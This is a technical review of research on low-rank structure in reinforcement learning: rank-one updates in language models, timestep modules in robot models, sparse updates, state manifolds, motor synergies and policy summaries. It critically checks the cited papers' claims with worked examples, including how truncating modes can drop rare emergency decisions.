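Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, kept the neural network but restricted its weights to

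θ = θ₀ + Pu

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the d numbers in u. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches about 90% of its usual performance. It was 4 for an inverted pendulum, out of 562 weights. Humanoid needed about 700 out of 166,673, and the Atari game Pong, played from screen images, about 6,000 out of a million.

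A low intrinsic dimension means that many weight settings work well. If a random four-dimensional slice through a 562-dimensional space usually contains a solution, the set of solutions must extend in nearly all directions. Many of these solutions may compute the same policy, but they need not, and ordinary training could end at any of them.

The number d does not indicate the rank of the policy's outputs. In the matching task with 100 states, training only β, the sharpness of the choice, could bring the agent arbitrarily close to the policy with 100 equal modes.

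### Compressing a whole space of policies

*From Parameters to Behaviors* (Tenedini et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to many policies at once. Its trained generator turns a short code into a full set of network weights, so different codes produce different behaviours. Todorov and Sabatelli cite this work as evidence that the space of behaviourally distinct policies is effectively low-dimensional, since the codes can be several orders of magnitude smaller than the weights without losing the range of behaviour.

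Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that the number of dimensions needed depends on how complex the environment is, not on the size of the network. This is plausible for behaviour, because making a network larger doesn't give a robot more ways to move. Todorov and Sabatelli consider their results consistent with the conjecture, but note that it is about policies, while their experiments studied value representations.

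As the first section noted, policies with short codes can still have high rank. One example is the family of 100 policies that choose action s + c in state s, wrapping from 100 back to 1, where c is a whole number from 0 to 99. The number c identifies each policy, but every policy uses all 100 actions equally often and has 100 equal modes. The code is short because the generator already contains the rule that the policies share. To explain one policy, an analyst would still have to work out that rule from the generator or from the network it produces.

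## The rank of the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network

Developers train large language models, and models that control robots from camera images, in two stages. Pretraining on text, images or demonstrations produces a policy that can already do part of the task, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. Such a policy is impractical to write as a table. A language model's state is all the text so far and its action is the next token (a word or part of one), so the table would need a row for every possible text and a column for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

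Researchers apply the SVD to the change ΔW that reinforcement learning makes to each weight matrix W. Each mode of ΔW has a size σ, a pattern v over the layer's inputs and a pattern u over its outputs. When the layer receives an input h, the mode adds σ⟨v, h⟩u to the layer's output. So v determines which inputs trigger the change, and u determines how the output changes. If a few modes account for the effect of training, an analyst could explain what reinforcement learning changed without explaining the whole network.

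### Gradient subspaces in continuous control

Work on smaller control networks looked at single training steps before anyone decomposed the updates of large models. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) studies the gradient, which is the direction in the space of all weights along which the training objective changes fastest. The researchers trained PPO and SAC agents on 12 simulated tasks. At regular checkpoints, they estimated the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the objective curves) from up to a million state–action pairs. They then found the 100 directions of greatest curvature and measured how much of the gradient g lies in the subspace that those directions span:

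share = ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

where P projects onto the 100 directions. A random subspace of that size would capture 100/n of the gradient on average, where n is the number of weights. That is 2% for the PPO networks, which had about 5,000 weights each. It is 0.14% for SAC's actor (the network that computes the policy) and 0.07% for its critic (the networks that estimate values).

The measured shares were well above these baselines. They were higher for critics than for actors, and often higher for SAC's actor than for PPO's. The researchers suggest that SAC's reuse of old data makes its training more like supervised learning, where earlier work had found the same effect. Across 100 random training settings per algorithm and task, the shares stayed high for the critics and usually for SAC's actor, but varied widely for PPO's. The evidence is therefore weakest for PPO's actor, and PPO is the algorithm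 most like those used on large models.

The subspace also changes during training. The overlap between the 100 directions at step 100,000 and those at later steps fell steadily, but it was still well above zero 400,000 steps later. In longer SAC runs, the overlap dropped slightly at about 1.1 million steps, when the replay buffer no longer held any data from step 100,000 or earlier. This suggests that the subspace depends on the agent's recent experience as well as on its weights.

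Even a fixed subspace wouldn't mean that the total update has few dimensions. Suppose the objective has a steep direction with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 1, and the weights are one unit away from the best value in both. The steep direction then accounts for 99.99% of the squared gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent corrects the weights in the steep direction in one step and in the flat one over several hundred. By the end, the weights have moved equally far in both directions.

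A single direction in weight space can be a matrix of any rank. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 100-by-100 weight matrix moves the weights in one direction, but the update has 100 equal singular values. Finding that gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace is therefore not evidence that weight updates are low-rank.

### One direction for mathematical reasoning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, decomposed the updates themselves. They studied models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, mainly from the Qwen family, which reinforcement learning had trained to solve mathematical problems. Their replacement test has four steps:

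1. Compute ΔW for each weight matrix and find its largest mode.
2. Discard all the other modes.
3. Scale up the remaining mode until it has the same norm as the whole of ΔW.
4. Add it to the original weights and test the model.

The rank-one models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy across six sets of questions, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The abstract describes this as over 99% of the gain from training, but that ratio also includes the accuracy the model had before training. If training raised accuracy from 40% to 53%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy would still have about 97% of the gain.

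The result also held in a very different task. A 4-billion-weight model that had learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself won 65% of its games against another language model, and the rank-one version won 62%.

In a model trained with DAPO, a recent policy-gradient method, step 3 multiplies the largest mode by about five, because the mode had on average only 19.3% of the update's norm (less than 4% of its squared norm). The relative distance between the resulting update and the true one is √(2 − 2 × 0.193), or 1.27, compared with 1 for no update at all. The rank-one model is therefore further from the trained weights than the original model is, even though it scores almost as well as the trained one. Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of the mode and found the best accuracy at about 0.7 times the full norm, which is still over three times the mode's original size.

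Other large modes, tested one at a time, also improved the model's reasoning, though by less. Cai and colleagues infer that these modes all contribute to the same change in behaviour. If so, amplifying one can make up for the loss of the others, which would explain the result even if the gain is not concentrated in a single mode. Removing the largest mode and keeping the rest would show whether the model needs it.

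They compared reinforcement learning with four other kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given solutions, and distillation trains it on a stronger model's outputs. On-policy distillation does this on text that the learning model writes itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers:

| Training method | Average norm of update | Largest mode's share of norm | MATH-500 performance with that mode only |
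|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues see rank-one dominance as distinctive of reinforcement learning, with weaker versions in on-policy distillation and DPO. But the order of the results in the last column also matches the size of the update exactly, with smaller updates doing better. If that column gives ratios of accuracy, like their main results, the fine-tuned model with one mode answered at most 2.5% of the questions correctly. The same base model had reached 62% after a twentieth of its DAPO training. The amplified mode must then have damaged the fine-tuned model. This is unsurprising, since step 3 multiplied the mode by 13 and the update was already about a thousand times larger than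 DAPO's. A fairer comparison would find the best strength for each training method separately.

Cai and colleagues also claim that the largest mode changes linearly during training. They predicted each checkpoint's accuracy from the mode's output pattern u and got an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, u has thousands of coordinates, far more than there are checkpoints, so the same method can give a high R² even for random vectors. With 20 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates, that R² would be about 0.995.

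Their forecasts are better evidence. For one 8-billion-weight model, they extrapolated the largest modes from the first 40% of training. This raised average accuracy from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% after full training. For two other algorithms, the forecast fell about two points short. However, the method fits each checkpoint's accuracy as a share of the final accuracy, which is unknown when training is only 40% complete.

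### Robot models and their timestep modules

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that start from random noise and turn it into a short sequence of movements over a few denoising steps. Components that they call timestep modules tell the network which step it is on. In the model π0.5, these modules convert the time of the step into a vector c. In each layer, a matrix W then converts c into a scale s, a shift b and a gate g, which modify the layer's activations h:

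z = (1 + s) ⊙ norm(h) + b

new h = h + g ⊙ F(z)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and F is the layer's main computation. Since s, b and g depend only on the denoising step, they do not change with the robot's observations or instructions.

Reinforcement learning changed 70–95% of the weights in the timestep modules, but less than 5% of those in the rest of the network's main layers. Oh and colleagues measured the approximate rank of each update as the number of modes needed to account for 95% of the sum of its squared singular values. Updates to the timestep modules needed 6 to 30 modes after reinforcement learning and 250 to 650 after behaviour cloning. Updates to the other layers had high rank under both kinds of training.

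They then tested which parts of the update the robot needs. On ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, π0.5 succeeded 42.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 89.1% afterwards. With only the trained timestep modules and the original weights everywhere else, it succeeded 87.5% of the time. With only the other trained weights, it reached 49.4%. The next test reduced the timestep updates to their four largest modes, or removed those four and kept the rest:

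| Benchmark | Before training | Trained timestep modules | Top four modes only | Without top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 22.6 |
| CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 48.7 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 79.6 |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 51.8 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, the top four modes preserve about 90% or more of the gain from the timestep modules. On the LIBERO tasks they preserve between a third and three quarters, although the gains there are small enough that chance could affect the result. The test also shows that the top modes are necessary, which the rank-one test on language models did not show. Removing them lowered success below its original level on every benchmark except ManiSkill.

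Most of the low rank comes from the way reinforcement learning uses these modules. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

−η(δ₁c₁ᵀ + … + δ_Kc_Kᵀ)

where K is the number of denoising steps, cₖ is the vector for step k, and δₖ is the gradient at the module's output, added up over all situations. The rank of this change can't exceed K, whatever the reward is. Oh and colleagues used five denoising steps in their own π0.5 runs. The vectors c also change during training, and common optimisers rescale each weight's step, so the final rank can be somewhat higher than K.

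Behaviour cloning has no such limit because it samples times from the whole denoising process. When Oh and colleagues restricted it to the few times used in reinforcement learning, its updates also became low-rank. They conclude that training on a few fixed times is the main cause. The low rank therefore depends little on what the robot learned from the reward. More surprisingly, a change that ignores both the camera and the instruction can more than double the success rate on ManiSkill.

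The results for GR00T, a family of robot models from NVIDIA, are much less clear. The released versions contain high-rank noise from low-precision training, so Oh and colleagues measured rank on short training runs of their own. With four denoising steps, the timestep updates needed only three or four modes. The replacement tests used the released versions:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained timestep modules | Top four modes only | Without top four |
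|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 49.4 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 62.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 65.2 |
| N1.5, LIBERO-Goal | 51.4 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
| N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.2 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the top modes still account for most of the gain despite the noise. That holds for N1.5 on LIBERO-Object, but on the other two benchmarks the timestep modules produced almost no gain to preserve. Averaged over all three, full training raised N1.5's success from 54.4% to 90.3%, while the timestep modules alone reached 61.3% and the other trained weights alone 57.9%. N1.5 evidently needs both sets of changes.

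N1.6 shows the opposite pattern. It reached 85.0% with full training, 84.8% with only the changes to the timestep modules, and 84.6% with only the changes to the other weights. Either set of changes was almost enough by itself, so if one part of an update reproduces the gain, other parts may be able to as well.

Oh and colleagues also examined what the timestep updates do in π0.5. The shift vector changed in a mostly new direction, whereas the scale and gate vectors changed more along their existing directions. Pushing the trained model's activations further along one of the shift directions raised success by another 2 to 4 percentage points, whereas pushing them along random directions did not. Projections onto the shift directions also predicted whether an episode would succeed, often almost perfectly. The control shuffled the outcomes but kept the same directions, so other directions might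 predict success just as well.

### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict the low-rank findings. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning and treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. In the four models whose rank they report, the average rank of the updates was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. They conclude that the updates don't lie in a low-rank subspace.

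A sparse matrix can easily have full rank, like the diagonal table in the matching task with 100 states. A sparse matrix with full rank can also have a dominant mode. For example, setting a random 80% of the entries in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of ones to zero almost certainly raises its rank from one to 1,000. Yet the largest singular value of the resulting matrix is about 200, and all the others are below about 26. The largest mode is still close to the original pattern, although it accounts for only about a fifth of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

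The two findings about language models are therefore compatible. Numerical rank counts every nonzero mode, however little it affects the model, while the replacement test shows whether one mode can produce the improvement. Cai and colleagues' figures also fit the high rank. In their DAPO model, the top 1% of modes held 36.5% of the update's norm, or about 13% of its squared norm, so the update is far from low-rank by the usual thresholds. Its largest mode still stands out, because it held 19.3% of the norm, whereas the largest mode in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random noise would hold about 3%.

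In π0.5, the timestep updates are dense and low-rank, while the updates to the other layers are sparse and high-rank. On ManiSkill, the sparse updates alone produced little of the gain.

Rounding may explain part of the sparsity. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At the learning rate of 0.000001 that Cai and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, a typical optimiser would need about 60 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far. Rounding could thus turn a small, smooth, low-rank change into a sparse one of nearly full rank.

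Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only about 7% in two models that DPO had trained on less familiar text. Removing the penalty for drifting away from the original model hardly affected the sparsity. Familiar text probably leads to smaller updates, which rounding would then make sparse, so both explanations may be right. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test the effect of the learning rate. Cai and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and a difference like that could explain some of the contrast between the two methods.

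In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but allowed only the previously changed weights to move. With DPO, average accuracy on five tests was 41.9% with this restriction and 40.3% without it. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2% with the restriction and 69.8% without it. They report that the weights of the two versions are identical to within 0.0001. Because that tolerance is ten times the one they used to detect changes, many of the trained weights might also be that close to their values before training.

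The set of changed weights was also fairly stable. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The paper interprets this as a sign of structure in the pretrained model. Rounding could also produce some of the overlap, because small weights are stored in finer steps and so register a change more easily in every run.

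### Low-rank adapters

Researchers can also force the update to be low-rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the update BA has rank at most 32. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA then trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Oh and colleagues trained π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial with adapters of rank 32. Adapters on the timestep modules, which the training software does not adapt by default, generally raised success sooner and to a higher final level than adapters on the usual layers. Both versions had the same rank limit, so the difference came from where the adapters were placed.

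Studies of language models report similar results. Mukherjee and colleagues mention studies in which reinforcement learning with LoRA performed competitively while using much less computation. Oh and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) among papers showing that reinforcement learning can succeed when it trains only a few parameters.

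Like the constrained agents in the previous section, a successful adapter shows that a good low-rank solution exists, but it does not show that unrestricted training finds one. Training only a sparse set of weights also succeeds, even though the resulting updates have nearly full rank. This suggests that many different updates can produce the same improvement, as does the low intrinsic dimension of some control tasks.

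### A small change to a complicated policy

A low-rank update is little evidence that the resulting policy is simple. Adding a rank-one matrix to W can lower its rank by at most one, so a full-rank weight matrix still has nearly full rank afterwards. The same is true of a policy's outputs. Suppose that, in the matching task with 100 states, training slightly raises the logit for action 1 in every state. This change has rank one, but if it is too small to change the best action in any state, the greedy policy still has 100 equal modes.

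In language models, much of the ability that the update brings out seems to be in the original model already. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of each answer from a rank-one model and let the original model finish it. The original model scored almost as well as the fully trained one. The trained model's answers often begin with words such as "Alright", followed by a restatement of the problem. The update may therefore mostly change how the model approaches a problem, while the mathematics still depends on the pretrained weights.

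The separation is even clearer in π0.5. Its timestep modules apply the same adjustment for every camera image and instruction, so these inputs affect the robot's actions only through the rest of the network. An analyst could understand all four top modes in each timestep matrix and still not know how the robot finds the object to pick up.

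## Whether the dominant patterns explain behaviour

A few modes can reproduce an agent's actions without explaining what the agent is doing. An analyst can start to work that out from outside the network, by studying the states the agent passes through and the way its joints move. In several trained robots, the states and joint movements both vary along only a few dimensions, but some of that simplicity comes from the robot's body and the laws of motion.

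### The states an agent reaches

A robot with 17 sensor readings could in principle be anywhere in a 17-dimensional space. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove that under certain conditions a learning agent stays close to a manifold (a smooth, possibly curved surface) of dimension at most

2d + 1

where d is the number of action dimensions. The number of sensor readings doesn't enter the bound.

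The theorem covers the states that the agent reaches from one starting state within a short time. It assumes a deterministic environment in which the actions enter the equation of motion linearly:

rate of change of s = g(s) + h₁(s)a₁ + … + h_d(s)a_d

Here g is the drift of the state when every action is zero, and hᵢ is the direction in which action i pushes the state. Tiwari and colleagues expand the motion to second order in time and treat higher-order terms as error. The drift traces a curve, which adds one dimension. Each action adds two more, one for the direction of its push and one because that push changes as the state moves. With d actions, the total is 2d + 1 dimensions.

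The policy must also be a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width and vanishing learning rate, where its output is linear in its weights. On HalfCheetah, such a linearised network matched the return of an ordinary one only at widths above about 32,000. The measured states came from networks with 400 hidden units.

For the measurement they trained DDPG agents on four robots, sampled states from test runs, and estimated the intrinsic dimension from nearest-neighbour distances. The standard versions of these robots give the following bounds:

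| Robot | Sensor readings | Torques | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 5 |

All four estimates lie below the bound, though Tiwari and colleagues plot them without listing values. An earlier preprint, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023), found dimensions close to d + 1 in similar measurements, or about seven for a robot with six torques.

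These estimates only weakly support the theorem. The theorem is about short stretches from a single state, whereas the samples come from whole runs by agents trained with different random seeds. A deterministic agent that always starts in the same state traces a one-dimensional curve, however complicated its policy is. If a state's two nearest neighbours come from the same run, the method may measure little more than that curve. Some sensor readings are also redundant. Reacher's 11 readings depend on only six quantities (two joint angles, two angular speeds and the target's two coordinates).

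The preprint also claimed a stronger theorem, that all the states reachable by any smooth policy form a manifold of dimension at most d + 1. This seems to be wrong. Its argument considers the states an agent reaches by holding one action for some length of time. For a car that drives at constant speed and controls only how sharply it turns, the claimed limit is two dimensions. But the car can reach the same place facing different ways by turning first left and then right, so its positions and headings fill three dimensions. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by restricting both the policies and the time.

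Tiwari and colleagues also tested a chain of quantities in which each one sets the rate of change of the one before, and a single action drives the last. A controller free to vary its action over time can bring this system to any state. They ran 1,000 policies drawn randomly from the linearised family, with between 3 and 10 quantities in the chain, and the estimated dimension of the resulting set of states never exceeded 3. These policies were untrained, so a low-dimensional set of states isn't by itself a sign of learned behaviour.

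A low-dimensional manifold of states also does not limit the number of modes in the policy, because it describes where the agent goes and not how its actions vary between states. In the matching task with 100 states, the states lie along a line, but the best policy has 100 equal modes.

### Joints that move together

In neuroscience, a motor synergy is a group of muscles or joints that vary together, so that a few commands can coordinate many of them. Chai and Hayashibe (2020), in *Motor Synergy Development in High-Performing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for synergies in simulated running robots trained with SAC and TD3. According to a Tohoku University news release, *Synergy Emergence in Deep Reinforcement Motor Learning*, the robots were HalfCheetah and FullCheetah, and neither algorithm received any information about synergies. Synergies still emerged, and their strength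 correlated with performance and energy efficiency. SAC scored better than TD3 on the measures used.

Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, give a formula for the synergy level, a measure they take from Chai and Hayashibe. It starts from a stretch of movement with each variable's mean subtracted. Let R²ₙ be the share of the squared variation that the n largest patterns reproduce. The synergy level is the average over all possible n:

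(R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²_N) / N

For six joints, the level is 1 if they always move in one fixed proportion, and (1/6 + 2/6 + … + 6/6)/6, or 0.58, if they vary independently and equally. A level of 0.8 is therefore only about halfway between the two.

Tanaka and colleagues used the measure to judge the quality of recorded movements. A robot that hardly moves can get a high synergy level, so they added a term that favours larger movements. They then trained a network to turn the combined score into a reward for each step. Over 200-step stretches from SAC agents, this reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.8 in seven of nine datasets, and 0.53 and 0.58 in the other two.

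They chose the weight of the added term by hand to maximise this correlation, which somewhat inflates the figures. Some datasets also mix half-trained agents with well-trained ones, and a difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. The score was still useful on human demonstrations of a robot arm picking up cans, where learning from it raised the success rate from 56.7% with plain imitation to 94.0%. But Tanaka and colleagues warn that a repeated failure can be highly coordinated, and that a successful recovery can need many dimensions.

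A small number of synergies also reveals little about a rhythmic movement. Suppose every joint swings at the same frequency, each with its own amplitude A and timing φ. Its angle is

A cos(ωt + φ) = A cos φ cos ωt − A sin φ sin ωt

so two patterns describe the whole movement, whether the robot has six joints or sixty. A gait with alternating legs and one with the legs half out of step both fit within two patterns. To tell them apart, an analyst has to read the entries of the patterns, which contain the amplitude and timing of each joint.

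### Body or policy

The body can simplify movement even before any learning. A joint has inertia, so it responds weakly to rapid changes in torque. For a freely swinging joint, a torque that alternates ten times as fast moves the joint a hundredth as far. A policy could therefore output complicated, jerky torques and still produce smooth joint angles that a few patterns can describe. This makes synergies in the joint angles poor evidence about the rank of the policy's outputs.

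*DynSyn* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for controlling simulated musculoskeletal bodies, which have more muscles than they need. The method derives groups of coordinated muscles from the body's dynamical structure, and the policy then adjusts this coordination to the task and the current state. The paper reports faster learning and greater robustness than with standard methods. An analyst who found the same muscle groups in a trained agent would discover something about the body, but perhaps little about what the agent itself had learned.

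However, the body can't explain all of Chai and Hayashibe's results. They compared two algorithms on the same robots and followed the synergies as they developed, so training must have contributed. Part of its effect may be to make movement less random. Tanaka and colleagues point out that an agent's actions start out random and become more regular as it learns. Independent noise in each joint spreads the variation over many patterns, so reducing the noise raises the synergy level even if the underlying gait is no simpler.

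An analyst could separate the body's effects from the policy's by recording the same body under three kinds of control: the trained agent with its action noise switched off, an untrained network, and random torques that change about as fast as the trained agent's. The analyst would then decompose both the torques and the joint angles. Patterns that appear in all the recordings probably come from the body, while patterns that appear only in the trained agent's torques are much better candidates for something the policy learned.

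### Reading individual modes

People may not be able to interpret a mode even when it belongs to the policy. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses a method from control engineering to find dominant modes inside a network. For one chosen input, it computes two tables of derivatives, B and C. B gives each hidden unit's response to a small change in each input, and C gives each output's response to a small change in each hidden unit. Only the last hidden layer has nonzero entries in C, because earlier layers affect the outputs through it. The modes are the eigenvectors of BBᵀCᵀC, and their sizes, called Hankel singular values, are the square roots of the eigenvalues.

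Moon demonstrates this on two tiny networks, neither of them a reinforcement learning agent. One has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and two outputs. Its modes have sizes of 0.198 and 0.003, so one dominates. Multiplying C by B gives the response of each output to each input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Output 2 | −0.11 | 0.10 |

This mode is easy to interpret. When input 1 rises relative to input 2, output 1 rises and output 2 falls. If the outputs drove a robot's left and right wheels, an analyst could call the mode "steering".

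The Hankel singular values here are exactly the singular values of CB, so they depend only on how the outputs respond to the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways would have the same values, so a dominant pattern identified from them isn't really an internal mode.

Moon ranks the hidden units and suggests using the ranking to guide pruning. That ranking can be badly wrong. In the other example, which has a single input, the mode is B rescaled to length one, regardless of the outputs. The top-ranked unit is in the first layer. Cutting all its outgoing connections would remove its effect on the output but leave it ranked first. Removing the units one at a time would reveal this problem, but Moon reports no such test.

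The modes also change from one input to another. At a second input, where many units were nearly switched off, the largest mode of the two-input network fell to 0.060 and shifted towards other units. To explain a policy this way, an analyst would have to repeat the calculation in many states and find that the patterns matched.

Networks with bilinear layers avoid that difficulty. A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and the product can be rewritten as a difference of two squares:

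(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

If w and v have the same length, the patterns w + v and w − v are at right angles. For every input x, the first raises the unit's output and the second lowers it. The sum of several such units is a quadratic function whose eigenvectors can be computed directly from the weights. Oozeer and colleagues (2024) applied this decomposition to agents with bilinear convolutional layers, which process images. The eigenvectors show what a layer responds to, but an experiment is still needed to establish that the agent's choices depend on a pattern.

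Such an experiment would start with a prediction based on the name an analyst has given a mode. If the mode is named "steer away from obstacles on the left", removing it should cause collisions on the left and leave behaviour on the right unchanged. Removing a random pattern of the same size should not have that effect. In the previous section's tests on robot models, removing the top four modes lowered success. This is causal evidence that the modes matter, but it doesn't show what any one of them means.

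Bottleneck dimensions are even harder to name. The axes that Todorov and Sabatelli's agents learned had no recognisable meaning, for a mathematical reason. If the next layer multiplies the bottleneck values h by a matrix W, rotating h by R and replacing W with WRᵀ leaves the output unchanged. The agent would behave the same whichever way its axes pointed, so there is little reason for a single axis to match a human concept. The arrangement of the points relative to one another can still be meaningful, because a rotation doesn't change it.

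### A polynomial instead of modes

A short formula is another way to summarise a policy. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial to a trained network's actions. They generate states by running the policy in a learned model of the environment, with some added noise, and record the network's average action in each. They then fit a weighted sum of candidate terms, such as speed or angle × speed², and repeatedly drop terms with small coefficients. They repeat the fit on many resampled versions of the data, which also shows where the fits disagree.

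In the swing-up task, a cart must swing an attached pole upright and keep it there. The polynomial has at most 55 coefficients, while the network has 4,674 parameters. From 15 slightly different starting positions, the two controllers followed very similar paths and performed comparably.

The number 55 matches a full cubic polynomial in five variables without a constant term (5 linear, 15 quadratic and 35 cubic terms). Each term is a product with one factor per variable, so it counts as one rank-one pattern in the PARAFAC sense. The swing-up controller is therefore close to a sum of at most 55 such patterns, all chosen in advance. Few people could picture the motion from 55 coefficients, but an engineer can differentiate the formula and analyse the stability of the controlled system, which is much harder with the network.

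The method did worse on a fluid flowing past a cylinder, where the agent acts on the cylinder to reduce drag. The network reduced drag by 8.7% and the polynomial by only 3.7%. The network had learned bang-bang control, which switches abruptly between full force in one direction and full force in the other. A cubic polynomial can't change that abruptly, so it applied weak control over too wide a region. Zolman and colleagues also found that the polynomial led the flow into states where the resampled fits differed, and then had difficulty returning it to the network's regular cycle.

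Modes have similar trouble with abrupt switches. Suppose two coordinates x and y both run from 0 to 1, and the action is +1 when x exceeds y and −1 otherwise. In a fine table with x along the rows and y along the columns, the two largest modes hold 81% of the squared size, and reaching 99% takes about 40. Together the two largest give the action

(4/π) sin(π(x − y))

which has the correct sign everywhere inside the table but is weak near the switching line, much like the polynomial on the cylinder. If the controller used only the sign and always applied full force, two modes would reproduce the policy exactly. Knowing that a policy is on–off can thus save dozens of modes. A polynomial for the switching boundary, with full force on either side, might also have worked better on the cylinder.

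### One emergency in a thousand decisions

In the switching example, truncation makes small errors in many states. Truncation can also lose a single decision completely. Suppose a car chooses "go" in 999 of 1,000 decisions and "brake" in the other, because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. A table with one row per decision has 999 rows of (1, 0) and one row of (0, 1).

Suppose a table records a driving policy's preferences in 1,000 situations, with 999 "go" rows of (1, 0) and one "brake" row of (0, 1) for a pedestrian in the road. Its singular values are √999 and 1, so the larger mode accounts for 99.9% of the table's squared size. Keeping only that mode leaves the "go" rows unchanged but turns the "brake" row into (0, 0). If the car defaults to "go" when the table gives no preference, it never brakes. With a reward of 1 for each correct decision and a penalty of 10,000 for hitting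 the pedestrian, the total reward falls from 1,000 to −9,001.

Braking has little effect on the usual measures. The stable rank is 1.001, the effective rank is 1.15, and one mode is enough to reach 99% of the sum of squares. The approximate rank based on unsquared singular values is 2, because the larger value makes up only 96.9% of their sum, short of the 99% threshold. But this rank also falls to 1, leaving out braking, once emergencies are rarer than about one in 9,800 decisions.

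Subtracting each row's mean preserves the decision here because "go" and "brake" are the only two alternatives. The rows become (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which a single mode reproduces exactly. If the car instead outputs a steering command and a brake pressure, subtracting their average changes the commands. Without the subtraction, 999 rows of full steering to one side or the other and one row of full braking again give singular values of 31.6 and 1, and truncation removes the braking.

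A sample of states may also miss the emergency altogether, and pruning unvisited states would then delete the response before anyone computed a mode.

Keeping one extra mode is enough only when there is one kind of emergency. If a robot needs ten recovery movements, each using a different combination of joints, the table can have ten small modes for them. This may be common, since Tanaka and colleagues remark that successful recoveries can be high-dimensional. A summary limited to the largest modes would then describe routine operation well but omit most of what the robot does when something goes wrong.

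### Weighting states by consequence

One response is to give more weight to the states where mistakes do more harm. The analyst picks a weight w for each state's row, multiplies the row by √w, keeps only the dominant patterns of the scaled table, and divides each row by √w. By Eckart and Young's theorem, this minimises the squared error for that number of patterns, with each row's error weighted by w.

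Suppose the braking row gets weight w and all the others get 1. The singular values become √999 and √w, so a summary that must capture 99% of the sum of their squares includes the braking mode once w exceeds about 10. If w is 10,000, the braking mode is the larger of the two, and a one-mode summary keeps braking but loses "go". Weighting can keep the important decision in the summary, but the policy still needs two modes.

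The reward offers a natural way to choose the weights. Let V(s) be the expected return of the original policy from state s, and let Q(s, a) be its Q-value for the action a that the truncated policy takes. Then

return lost = expected discounted sum of V(s) − Q(s, a)

over the states that the truncated agent visits. States with a large difference deserve a large weight. Since those states depend on the truncation, the analyst would have to truncate, run the agent, recompute the weights and repeat.

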